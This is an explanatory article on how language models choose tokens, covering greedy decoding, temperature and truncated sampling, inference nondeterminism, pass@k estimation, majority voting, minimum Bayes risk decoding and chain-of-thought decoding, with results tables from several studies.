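# Greedy decoding, sampling and the correct reasoning paths that language models miss

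## What do greedy decoding and sampling do?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and a decoding method picks one. Greedy decoding, the simplest method, always picks the most probable token. It produces one answer per question, and on mathematics or programming problems that answer is sometimes wrong even though the same model would have reached the right one if a different token had been picked at some step. How often this happens, and how much computation it takes to find the better answer, depends on where the probabilities come from and how the decoding method uses them.

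### From a prompt to a token

The model reads the prompt and computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in a fixed vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to one. The decoding method then picks a token, the program appends it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the longer text. A reasoning path is one complete output, from the first token to the final answer. Its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it.

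*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI agents, has a toy example with a vocabulary of four tokens. A customer wants a refund, and the next token can be "look up order" (score 2.5), "escalate case" (1.35), "ask to clarify" (1.0) or "deny request" (−1.0). The table shows the chance of each token under different decoding methods. Branch ranks start at 0, which is the greedy choice.

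| Decoding method | Look up order (rank 0) | Escalate case (rank 1) | Ask to clarify (rank 2) | Deny request (rank 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Sampling, temperature 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.760 | 0.240 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.649 | 0.206 | 0.145 | 0 |

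Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to the probabilities. At temperature 1 the program uses the model's own probabilities, so it draws each complete path with the probability the model gives it. At any other temperature T, the program divides every score by T before the softmax, which is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Temperatures below 1 favour the most likely token, and temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. Temperature 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software uses greedy decoding at that setting.

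Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, drops the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the toy example, the first two tokens reach only 0.839, so a threshold of 0.9 also keeps the third. Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that a fixed k lets in implausible tokens after "The capital of France is" but may cut good ones at the opening of a story. Implausible tokens are worth cutting because the chance of picking one grows with the length of the output. If together they hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token output sampled without a cutoff will almost certainly contain at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake.

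Truncation can remove correct paths. Temperature leaves every token some chance, however small, but top-k and top-p set the probabilities of the dropped tokens to exactly zero. If the right answer to the refund request began with "deny request", neither truncated method in the table could produce it.

### Greedy decoding does not always repeat itself

In practice, greedy decoding can return different paths for the same prompt, although in theory it always returns the same one. This happens because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20 gets 0, but one that subtracts 10^20 from itself before adding 0.1 gets 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. The resulting differences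 are tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they are enough to swap rank 0 with rank 1, and the text then continues from a different token.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, recorded two greedy runs on the same question in which the most probable next word differed. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. They also ran several models on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition mathematics exam, varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Computing in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision removed this variation.

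Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, rejects that explanation in its 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, because the same matrix multiplication on the same data gave identical results 1,000 times in a row. The company instead attributes the changes to batch size, which varies with server load. It asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that keeps the order of addition the same for any batch size, all 1,000 responses matched.

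Most such changes have little effect on the final answers. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, swapped one library for computing attention (the operation that lets a model combine information across a text) for another. The swap altered 55% of Qwen3-8B's greedy outputs on 256 school mathematics problems, compared with under 1% for reruns with the same library, but accuracy only moved from 90.2% to 92.6%. Still, one greedy failure is weaker evidence than it seems that a model can't solve a problem. If the correct branch was almost tied with the one taken, the model might have taken it on a busier server.

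### Chains of thought and kinds of model

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. These steps make the path long, and the path could have gone differently at each token. Yuan and colleagues allowed their reasoning models up to 32,768 tokens per answer.

A model's training also matters, because it moves probability from some paths to others. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of open models that includes the main types. A base model has learned only to predict text, and the Olmo 3 base models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of it in the first stage. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on example requests with good responses, and often on pairs of better and worse responses, so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. Olmo 3 Instruct is of this type, though it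 also had a round of reinforcement learning.

In RL training, a model samples answers to problems, an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong, and the training raises the probability of outputs like those marked right. Olmo 3 RL-Zero starts RL directly from the base model, while Olmo 3 Think first goes through two rounds of training on examples.

Labels such as "base" are less precise than they sound. The Olmo team deliberately included instruction data and purpose-written chains of thought in the later part of its base model's training. Reinforcement learning papers also tend to call their starting model the "base", even when it has already been instruction-tuned.

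### Counting successes over several attempts

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, averaged over problems. Under sampling, it differs from greedy accuracy because a sampled attempt at a problem might succeed 30% of the time, while the greedy path for that problem is either right or wrong. Pass@k, or coverage, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

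Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) use two imaginary models in *Beyond Pass@k* to show how much pass@1 and pass@k can differ. The first has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while the second always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten attempts the first reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%.

If a model draws a certain type of path 2% of the time, the chance that 100 samples all miss it is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so it appears at least once with a probability of about 87%. This example uses a type of path because any single long path is extremely rare. Even if each of 300 tokens had a probability of 0.9, the exact sequence would come up about twice in 10^14 draws. The chance of sampling a right answer therefore depends on the probability mass, the total probability of all the paths that end in that answer.

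In practice nobody knows p, and researchers have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of samples. The standard method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex programming models. They draw n samples for each problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones and compute

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

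where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include no correct one. Averaging the result over problems gives the estimate.

Simply substituting the observed rate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives an estimate of pass@k that is too low on average. With a true rate of 2%, 200 samples and k = 100, it averages about 80% over repeated experiments, while the estimator of Chen and colleagues averages the correct 87%. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists when the number of samples n is smaller than the number of attempts k.

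The best temperature depends on k, the number of attempts per problem. For one Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature helps when k is large because it makes the attempts more varied, and pass@k needs only one of them to be correct.

Pass@k also requires a way to tell which attempt is correct, for which Chen and colleagues used unit tests. With 100 samples per problem, one of their models wrote at least one working program for 77.5% of problems. When they submitted only the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, the model solved 44.5%.

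Majority vote, also known as self-consistency, needs no checker. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes it as sampling several chains of thought and voting over their answers. The most common answer wins, even if it has less than half the votes. A correct answer that the model gives 2% of the time will usually appear among 100 samples, but it will get only about two votes, so it loses unless the votes for wrong answers are split very widely.

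### What it means for a correct path to exist

The claim that a model "has" a correct path for a problem can mean very different things. Most literally, it means that the path has a nonzero probability, which is nearly always true. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so without truncation every finite output, whether a correct proof or gibberish, has a nonzero probability. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) make this point in *The Invisible Leash?* and add that many correct outputs are "effectively invisible under finite sampling".

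Dragoi and colleagues show that a nonzero probability of sampling the right answer is very weak evidence that a model can solve a problem. On a set of probability problems whose test answers took only 30 different values, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered every problem correctly at least once in 8,192 attempts (a pass@k of 100%). Random guessing among 30 values would find the right one within 100 attempts about 97% of the time.

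A more demanding meaning is that the correct path starts from one of the model's top few tokens at some position. Checking this takes little compute. A program can force each of the ten most likely first tokens in turn, continue greedily from each and compare the ten answers, roughly as the first-token branching experiments do. Such a search can reach tokens that sampling rarely draws. In the refund example, trying each of the four tokens in turn reaches "deny request" on the fourth run, while sampling at temperature 1 would need 52 runs on average.

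The claim can also mean that a correct path turns up within a practical number of samples. Wu and colleagues define the relevant quantity as the total probability that the decoding settings in use give to outputs that pass the checker. If that probability is s, then n samples contain at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n, so they rarely contain one when s is far below 1/n. A 95% chance of at least one success takes 149 samples if s is 2% and about 30,000 if s is 0.01%. Changing the temperature or the truncation changes s, so a path that is practical to find under one setting may not be under another. The measured coverage curves show how success grows with n.

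Branch rank and sampling budget are the useful measures because each has a defined procedure that takes a known amount of compute, and each can produce a negative result. The two can disagree about the same problem. A correct path behind a 1% token can be easy to find by trying the top ten tokens, yet be missing from most batches of 50 samples. A search that branches only once will miss any path that has to depart from the greedy choice in three places, even if the model samples paths like it 10% of the time.

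## Why can choosing the likeliest next token miss a correct path?

Greedy decoding can miss a correct path in three ways. The path it follows may not be the likeliest one, the likeliest path may not end in the likeliest answer, and the likeliest answer may be wrong. A better search for likely text helps only if the likeliest path is correct. Voting among sampled answers can help even when that path is wrong, but only if the likeliest answer is correct.

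### Greedy decoding can miss the likeliest path

A model that writes two tokens might give probability to only four sequences: 0.40 to "ab" and 0.20 each to "ba", "bb" and "bc". The first token is then "a" with probability 0.40 and "b" with probability 0.60, so greedy decoding picks "b". The three second tokens that can follow "b" tie at one third each. Whichever one greedy decoding picks, the full sequence has a probability of 0.20, half that of "ab".

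This happens because a token's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that continue from it, and "b" leads only because three paths share it. Aboulalaâ calls greedy decoding myopic because picking the largest probability at each step need not give the largest product. Lowering the temperature makes the problem worse in this example. At temperature 0.5, the chance of "b" rises to 69%, so the model writes its likeliest sequence 31% of the time instead of 40%. The method in *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) raises the probabilities of whole paths to a power, which would favour "ab" instead.

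Beam search is the usual attempt to fix this. It keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial outputs, extends each by one token, and again keeps only the most probable. A beam of two would keep both "a" and "b" and find "ab", but on longer outputs the most probable path can still drop out of the beam early.

*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) measured how often this happens in machine translation, using an exact search. Each added token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below one, so the probability can only fall as the translation grows. The search can therefore abandon a partial translation once it is less likely than the likeliest complete one found so far. On 2,169 sentences translated from English to German, greedy decoding missed the model's likeliest translation 73.6% of the time. Beam search missed it 57.7% of the time with a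 beam of ten and still 53.6% with a beam of 100.

Missing the most likely path lowers accuracy only if that path is right. Suppose "ab" is a wrong answer, while "ba", "bb" and "bc" are three ways of writing the right one. Greedy decoding then gives the right answer, while a perfect search for the most likely path gives the wrong one.

### The likeliest path may not have the likeliest answer

Suppose a model has one path to a wrong answer, with a probability of 0.30, and five paths to the right answer, with a probability of 0.12 each. Other answers share the remaining 0.10. A search that always finds the most probable path returns the wrong answer, although the right answer has a total probability of 0.60. Reasoning problems are prone to this because there are many ways to word, order or derive the same solution.

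Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, write the probability of an answer a as

m(a) = Σ p(z) · p(a | z),

where the sum runs over all chains of thought z. A real model has far too many of them for anyone to add up the sum directly, but sampling estimates it. Each sampled path ends in a given answer with exactly that answer's total probability, so the share of samples that reach the answer is an unbiased estimate of m(a). No path has to turn up twice for this to work.

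In the example, a single sample is right 60% of the time, while the perfect search is never right. Among 100 samples, the right answer gets about 60 votes, give or take five, and the wrong one about 30. A majority vote therefore returns the right answer more than 99% of the time.

Searching for the likeliest path and voting on answers are solutions to two different decision problems. As Aboulalaâ points out, picking an output is a decision that needs its own measure of how bad each mistake is (a loss function). Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, show that many decoding methods fit one such scheme, called minimum Bayes risk decoding. It gives each candidate output y the score

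Σ p(y′) · u(y, y′),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′, and u, the utility, says how good y would be if y′ were the right output. The candidate with the highest score wins.

If u is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, a path's score is its own probability, so the rule returns the most likely path. If u is instead 1 whenever the final answers match, a path's score is the total probability of its final answer, and estimating this total from samples gives majority vote. The table shows both scores for the example.

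| Path | Its probability | Score if whole texts must match | Score if final answers must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The path to the wrong answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Each of the five paths to the right answer | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

Under whole-text matching, a correct solution that differs from the reference by one word scores no better than gibberish. Aboulalaâ concludes that maximising the probability of the whole text is the wrong objective, not just an imperfect one. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) applies minimum Bayes risk decoding to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, whose "consensus" results use the same method with exact matching. The number of samples needed is manageable. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that, under certain assumptions, the method approaches the optimum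 at a rate of 1/√n for n samples, so four times as many samples halve the remaining gap.

### Likeliest outputs in machine translation

Translation researchers encountered this problem before reasoning models existed. When Stahlberg and Byrne replaced beam search with an exact search, which finds the model's likeliest output, the translations became far worse. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 30.3 with a beam of ten to 2.1. Greedy decoding scored 29.3 despite its search errors. For 51.8% of the sentences, the model's likeliest output was an empty translation.

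Stahlberg and Byrne saw this as a failure of the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attributed much of the problem to the rule of choosing the single likeliest output. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, drew 1,000 samples per sentence and summed the probabilities of the distinct translations. On sentences held out from the training data, the samples covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the total probability on average, depending on the language pair. On the Nepali and Sinhala test sets, they covered less than 1%.

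On the Nepali and Sinhala test sets, the output of beam search appeared among the 1,000 samples for only 4.8% to 8.4% of sentences. The empty translation was also rare. For most sentences it was never sampled, and for the rest it appeared 1.2 times on average. An empty translation is never right, so any probability the model gives it is a flaw. But a flaw that affects about one sample in a thousand does serious harm only if the decoding rule looks for the single likeliest output.

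Eikema and Aziz then tried minimum Bayes risk decoding with 30 samples. Exact matching would have been useless, because in every Nepali and Sinhala test, all 1,000 samples were different for more than half of the sentences. They used METEOR, a measure of similarity between translations, both as the utility and to score the results. The method averaged 26.0 on the Nepali and Sinhala tests, against 24.3 for beam search, but on the German tests it scored 34.4 against 37.1. Pooling samples thus helped most where the models were least certain, but it was not a general replacement for beam search.

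Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) show in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a perfectly trained model's likeliest output can be bad. Suppose a small share of the training examples contains one of ten bad outputs instead of a good one. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, a good one stays the likeliest as long as the bad share is below one third. If a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, the bad share would have to be below about 8 in 10^30. The probability of a good output is split among so many versions that almost any repeated error is likelier than each of them.

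Choosing the most likely output can avoid other errors, such as small random slips. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model that writes 100-word stories and misspells each word with a probability of 1 in 10. Its most likely story has no mistakes, but a typical sample has ten, and only about one sample in 38,000 has none. If a model's reasoning errors were all slips like these, searching for likely paths would be a good strategy. Voting can also work despite such slips, provided that they lead to many different wrong answers.

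### How far the translation results apply to reasoning

Yoshida and colleagues found the same fault in a general language model. They used exact search to find the most likely output of LLaMA-7B, a base model, for each of 1,000 prompts, and that output was empty for 70.7% of them. The share was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. When LLaMA-7B's most likely output was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer.

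A mathematics problem also has a single answer, but the chain of thought before it can take countless forms. The likeliest complete output could therefore be a short one that skips the working. This is an inference, because exact search is impractical for outputs as long as a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens. When Yoshida and colleagues searched for the likeliest output of a given length, the computation required limited them to 12 tokens.

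Arzhantsev and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Single samples were right 80.6% of the time. A method that favours more likely whole paths scored 76.2%, and a majority vote over 32 samples scored 92.0%. These results fit the idea that the right answer's probability is divided among many paths, although the method that scored 76.2% only approximates a preference for likely paths and does not find the most likely one.

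Majority voting raised the same model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, only from 22.7% for single samples to 22.9%. Voting estimates an answer's total probability well only if a program can tell that two outputs give the same answer, and two correct programs rarely have identical text. Arzhantsev and colleagues instead generate several chains of thought and then write one answer, choosing tokens that are probable after all of them. This raised the score to as much as 28.0%.

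### The likeliest answer can be wrong

Now suppose that the paths to a wrong answer have a total probability of 0.60 and include the single most likely path, while the paths to the right answer total 0.30. One sample is right 30% of the time. A vote over 100 samples is almost never right, and a perfect search for the most likely path always returns the wrong answer. Both methods work as designed, but they fail because the model gives the wrong answer more probability.

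Pre-training does not ensure that a language model's likeliest next token lies on a correct path. Aboulalaâ notes that the training objective has no term for truth, so even a well-calibrated probability measures how often a token comes next in similar text, not how often the resulting statement is correct. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) divides a decoding method's error into estimation error, which shrinks as the number of samples grows, and model error, which does not. It finds that model error is typically larger for methods that rely on the probability of a path than for voting.

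With enough samples, a vote settles on the model's most common answer. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the vote's accuracy on any one problem therefore tends to either 100% or 0%, as long as one answer is strictly the most common. They analysed 256 samples per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MATH-500. The right answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems, but the vote returned it for only 45%, and it had reached that level by about 64 samples. More than half of the samples were right on only 20% of the problems. In most of the vote's successes, then, the right answer won without a majority because the wrong samples were spread across many different answers.

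Voting over many samples can raise average accuracy while lowering the chance of a right answer on most questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared a vote over 64 samples with a single sample on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, the average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, but the chance fell on 65.7% of the questions. The averages rose because a few large gains, of up to 70 percentage points, outweighed many losses. Both models are small and get most of these questions wrong, so voting should hurt a smaller share of questions where a model's most common answer is usually right.

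Stronger models still have the problem. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 recent competition problems to three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. A majority vote over 16 samples was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one sample was right in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, at least one sample was right 43% of the time, so in the other 57% no method of choosing among those samples could have succeeded.

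Ma and Zhang also drew eight more answers from the same model and switched only if at least five of them agreed on a different answer. This rarely changed the result, and it never did when they required seven to agree. Running eight programs written by the model worked better. When they required six matching results, the programs corrected about 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturned no right ones.

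## What does branching at the first token reveal?

A majority vote can also fail because random samples rarely include the kind of path that works. Wang and Zhou (2024) showed this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, using base models that usually answered mathematics questions straight away and got them wrong. When the researchers forced a less likely first token, the same models often wrote out their working and reached the right answer. They used this observation to build a method called chain-of-thought decoding (CoT-decoding).

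### How CoT-decoding works

The prompt labels the question "Q" and ends with "A:". It contains no worked examples and no request for reasoning. A base model needs at least this much formatting to answer the question instead of continuing it.

The program takes the ten most probable first tokens, ranked 0 to 9, and continues greedily from each. The procedure is deterministic, so the paths from ranks 1 to 9 differ from the greedy path only because of the forced first token.

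Next, the program finds the final answer in each path, for example by taking the last number, and computes the answer confidence

Δ = (1/n) Σ (p₁ − p₂),

where the sum runs over the n tokens of the answer, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most probable tokens at each position, given all the text before it. Suppose the answer is "60", written as two tokens. If the top two candidates have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.26 at the first position and 0.50 and 0.42 at the second, the gaps are 0.04 and 0.08, and Δ is 0.06. A Δ near 1 means that the model put almost all its probability on a single token throughout the answer.

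The simpler version of CoT-decoding returns the path with the highest Δ. The other version adds up Δ over all paths that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the largest total, like a majority vote in which confident paths count for more. Neither version needs the correct answer to make its choice, so the method's accuracy is what a user would get. That accuracy can't exceed the share of problems for which at least one of the ten paths is correct.

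Wang and Zhou also discard paths that are empty, reach the length limit or end in a question mark. They added the last filter because models sometimes just repeat the question.

### The glasses problem

One of the paper's examples is a shopping problem. A glass costs 5 dollars, but every second glass costs only 60% of that, and a customer wants 16. Eight glasses at 5 dollars and eight at 3 dollars come to 64 dollars.

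On the greedy path, PaLM-2 Large, a Google base model, answers 60 with a Δ of 0.029. The paths from ranks 1, 2 and 7 also lead straight to 60, with Δ values of 0.058, 0.058 and 0.032. The path from rank 9 begins "We can calculate", multiplies 16 by 5 to get 80, subtracts the 16 saved by a 40% discount on eight glasses, and reaches 64 with a Δ of 0.994. A majority vote among these five paths would pick 60 by four to one, but both versions of CoT-decoding pick 64 because the Δ values of the four wrong paths total only 0.177.

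Δ probably differs because many numbers are plausible right after the question, so the model spreads its probability among them. After "80 – 16 =", hardly any number but 64 fits. Δ therefore reflects how firmly the preceding text determines the answer, and a wrong calculation can determine it just as firmly as a right one.

In another of their examples, a child has 3 apples, the father has 2 more than the child, and the question is how many they have together. One path from Mistral-7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, consists only of "3+2=5", which is the father's share rather than the total of 8. That path has a Δ of 0.902, while two paths with correct working have 0.956 and 0.931, so picking the path with the highest Δ gives the right answer. Adding up Δ for each answer gives the wrong one, because the five paths that end in 5 total 1.97 and the two that end in 8 total 1.89.

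The reasoning can be very short. When asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, PaLM-2 Large answered "odd" on the greedy path. On the path that began with the rank-3 token, it wrote "1964, an even year", with a Δ of 0.949. On a test built from a list of 100 celebrities, greedy decoding was right 57% of the time, close to chance, while CoT-decoding was right 95% of the time. The model could evidently recall most of the birth years, but it could reliably tell whether a year was even only after writing it down.

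### Accuracy compared with other decoding methods

The main test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. None of the methods in this table used a prompt that asked for reasoning.

| Method | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling, k = 10 | 4.9% | – |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.9 | 6.4% | – |
| Beam search, beam of ten | 6.7% | – |
| Sampling, temperature 0.7 | 7.5% | – |
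| Greedy decoding | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Majority vote, ten samples | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| CoT-decoding, highest Δ | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| CoT-decoding, largest summed Δ | 25.3% | 64.1% |

The majority vote is the fairest comparison because it also generates ten complete paths. It scored 3 points higher than greedy decoding for Mistral-7B and about 6 points higher for PaLM-2 Large, while CoT-decoding scored 15 and 28 points higher.

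Wang and Zhou attribute the difference to the first token. Most of the probability there falls on tokens that start a direct answer, so random samples seldom begin any other way, while CoT-decoding tries the rank 9 token as often as the rank 0 token.

The two researchers also read the outputs for the first 100 problems by hand. In 88% of cases, the path with the highest Δ contained a chain of thought. CoT-decoding solved 72% of these problems, greedy decoding solved 44%, and choosing the most probable of the ten paths solved 37%.

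The researchers branched only at the first token partly because a model that starts with a wrong answer, such as "5" in the apple problem, rarely recovers.

### Where the gains are smaller

Wang and Zhou tested the limits of the method by giving PaLM-2 Large artificial tasks with adjustable difficulty. In the coin-flip task, several people in turn either flip a coin or leave it alone, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. In the web-of-lies task, the model has to work out from a chain of statements whether someone is telling the truth. The arithmetic task uses expressions that vary in length and in how deeply their brackets are nested.

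| Task and level | Greedy | CoT-decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip, 2 people | 70.0% | 94.0% |
| Coin flip, 3 people | 53.0% | 57.0% |
| Coin flip, 4 people | 48.0% | 55.0% |
| Web of lies, 3 statements | 76.0% | 87.0% |
| Web of lies, 4 statements | 58.0% | 63.0% |
| Web of lies, 5 statements | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Arithmetic, depth 0, length 3 | 39.0% | 56.0% |
| Arithmetic, depth 0, length 4 | 19.0% | 42.0% |
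| Arithmetic, depth 2, length 3 | 8.0% | 35.0% |
| Arithmetic, depth 2, length 4 | 0.0% | 16.0% |

On the coin-flip and web-of-lies tasks, the gains are large only at the easiest level. Guessing would score about 50% on both tasks. Most levels have 100 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 5 points, so the gains of 4 to 7 points at the harder levels could be due to chance.

In arithmetic, by contrast, the gains are 17, 23, 27 and 16 points, so they do not shrink steadily as the expressions get harder. The share of problems that CoT-decoding solves still falls with each increase in difficulty, from 56% to 16%.

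Wang and Zhou concluded from the paths that the model could write a correct chain of thought when a problem needed one or two steps but struggled with three or more. On these longer problems, branching still produced worked solutions, but with mistakes. In the coin-flip task, the model made errors in tracking which side was up. In arithmetic, it often calculated from left to right, so that 6 + 8 × 3 + 5 became 47 instead of 35. On the harder expressions, accuracy rose only when the program tried more first tokens, which suggests that the correct paths started from lower-ranked tokens. Wang and Zhou add that for some complex tasks, none of the top tokens may lead to a useful path.

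Instruction tuning also reduces the gains, because its training examples include many worked solutions. The table compares two versions of Mistral-7B. MultiArith is a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and year parity is the test with celebrities' birth years.

| Test | Base: greedy | Base: CoT-decoding | Tuned: greedy | Tuned: CoT-decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.9% | 25.1% | 31.2% | 38.2% |
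| MultiArith | 14.3% | 45.7% | 37.8% | 66.5% |
| Year parity | 35.0% | 66.0% | 62.2% | 73.5% |

Trying more first tokens made less difference for the tuned model, so Wang and Zhou infer that tuning had moved most of the paths that show reasoning steps into the first few ranks. The tuned version of PaLM-2 Large reached 67.8% on GSM8K with greedy decoding. CoT-decoding brought the base version to 63.2%, which closes 86% of the gap between the two without further training.

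The gain on MultiArith shrank only slightly, from 31.4 to 28.7 points. One reason may be that the tuned Mistral-7B still sometimes gave its answer before its reasoning. On a problem about buying hot dogs for a party, its greedy path began with 16 dollars, gave a calculation that came to 8 dollars, then repeated 16. The path from rank 1 began with "Let's break down the problem" and reached the correct answer, 12 dollars.

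### What happens when the prompt asks for reasoning

Wang and Zhou conclude that base models have reasoning abilities that greedy decoding hides. Their results more firmly support a narrower claim, that greedy decoding fell short mostly because it didn't write out steps, which the prompt hadn't asked for. If so, asking for steps should fix much of the problem without any search. They tested this with a zero-shot reasoning prompt, which asks for steps but gives no worked examples. These are the GSM8K results with that prompt.

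| Method, with the reasoning prompt | Paths per problem | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 17.5% | 75.1% |
| Majority vote | 10 | 39.4% | 85.3% |
| CoT-decoding, highest Δ | 10 | 40.2% | 78.6% |
| CoT-decoding, largest summed Δ | 10 | 48.4% | 87.0% |

For PaLM-2 Large, one greedy path with the prompt (75.1%) did better than ten branches without it (63.2%), using about a tenth of the computation. The comparison slightly favours the prompt, because Wang and Zhou allowed PaLM-2 up to 256 tokens per answer with it and 128 without it. Still, the prompt alone raised greedy accuracy by 40 points, and the best ten-path method added another 12. Greedy decoding without the prompt therefore missed correct answers on this model mostly because it didn't produce written steps.

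Mistral-7B is a partial exception. Its greedy path was often a poor choice even when the prompt asked for steps: greedy decoding reached only 17.5%, less than the 25.1% CoT-decoding achieved without the prompt. But with the prompt, forcing the first token was no longer the only way to find a better path. A majority vote over ten ordinary samples scored 39.4%, almost the same as the 40.2% for the branch with the highest Δ. On PaLM-2 Large, the vote was clearly better than the branch with the highest Δ. The version with summed Δ did best on both models, but it beat the vote by less than 2 points on PaLM-2 Large.

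Wang and Zhou partly accept this reading. They write that existing prompts "mostly serve the role of bringing those inherent reasoning paths forward". Their experiment adds evidence that the prompt did not have to teach the models to reason about school mathematics, since a base model can write a correct worked solution without being asked for one. They think that prompts with worked examples do teach something on the harder artificial tasks. In web of lies, for instance, the examples show the model how to record who is truthful after every statement, and the model then mostly copies that procedure.

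### Reruns and newer models

A later rerun supports the original result. In *GCoT-Decoding*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, again without a reasoning prompt. On GSM8K, CoT-decoding roughly doubled the accuracy of greedy decoding for each model and beat a majority vote over ten samples.

| Model | Greedy | Majority vote | CoT-decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
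| Mistral-7B | 10.5% | 16.3% | 21.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 11.6% | 17.2% | 25.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% | 28.5% | 36.3% |

The gains again depended on the task. When models had to judge whether a sentence about sport was plausible, CoT-decoding raised Gemma-7B's accuracy from 61.2% to 68.4% but left Llama-3.1-8B at about 51%, close to guessing. Wang and Zhou had also found no gain on this task with PaLM-2 Large.

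Luo and colleagues also found that the method is sensitive to where they measured Δ. They first used the last number in each path. When they instead added "So the answer is:" to the end of the path and measured Δ on the text that followed, accuracy on GSM8K and MultiArith often fell back towards that of greedy decoding. A plausible reason is that a model has high confidence when it repeats an answer it has just given, whether or not the answer is right. Wang and Zhou used almost the same phrase with PaLM-2, but only to locate the answer in the original path, where they then measured Δ.

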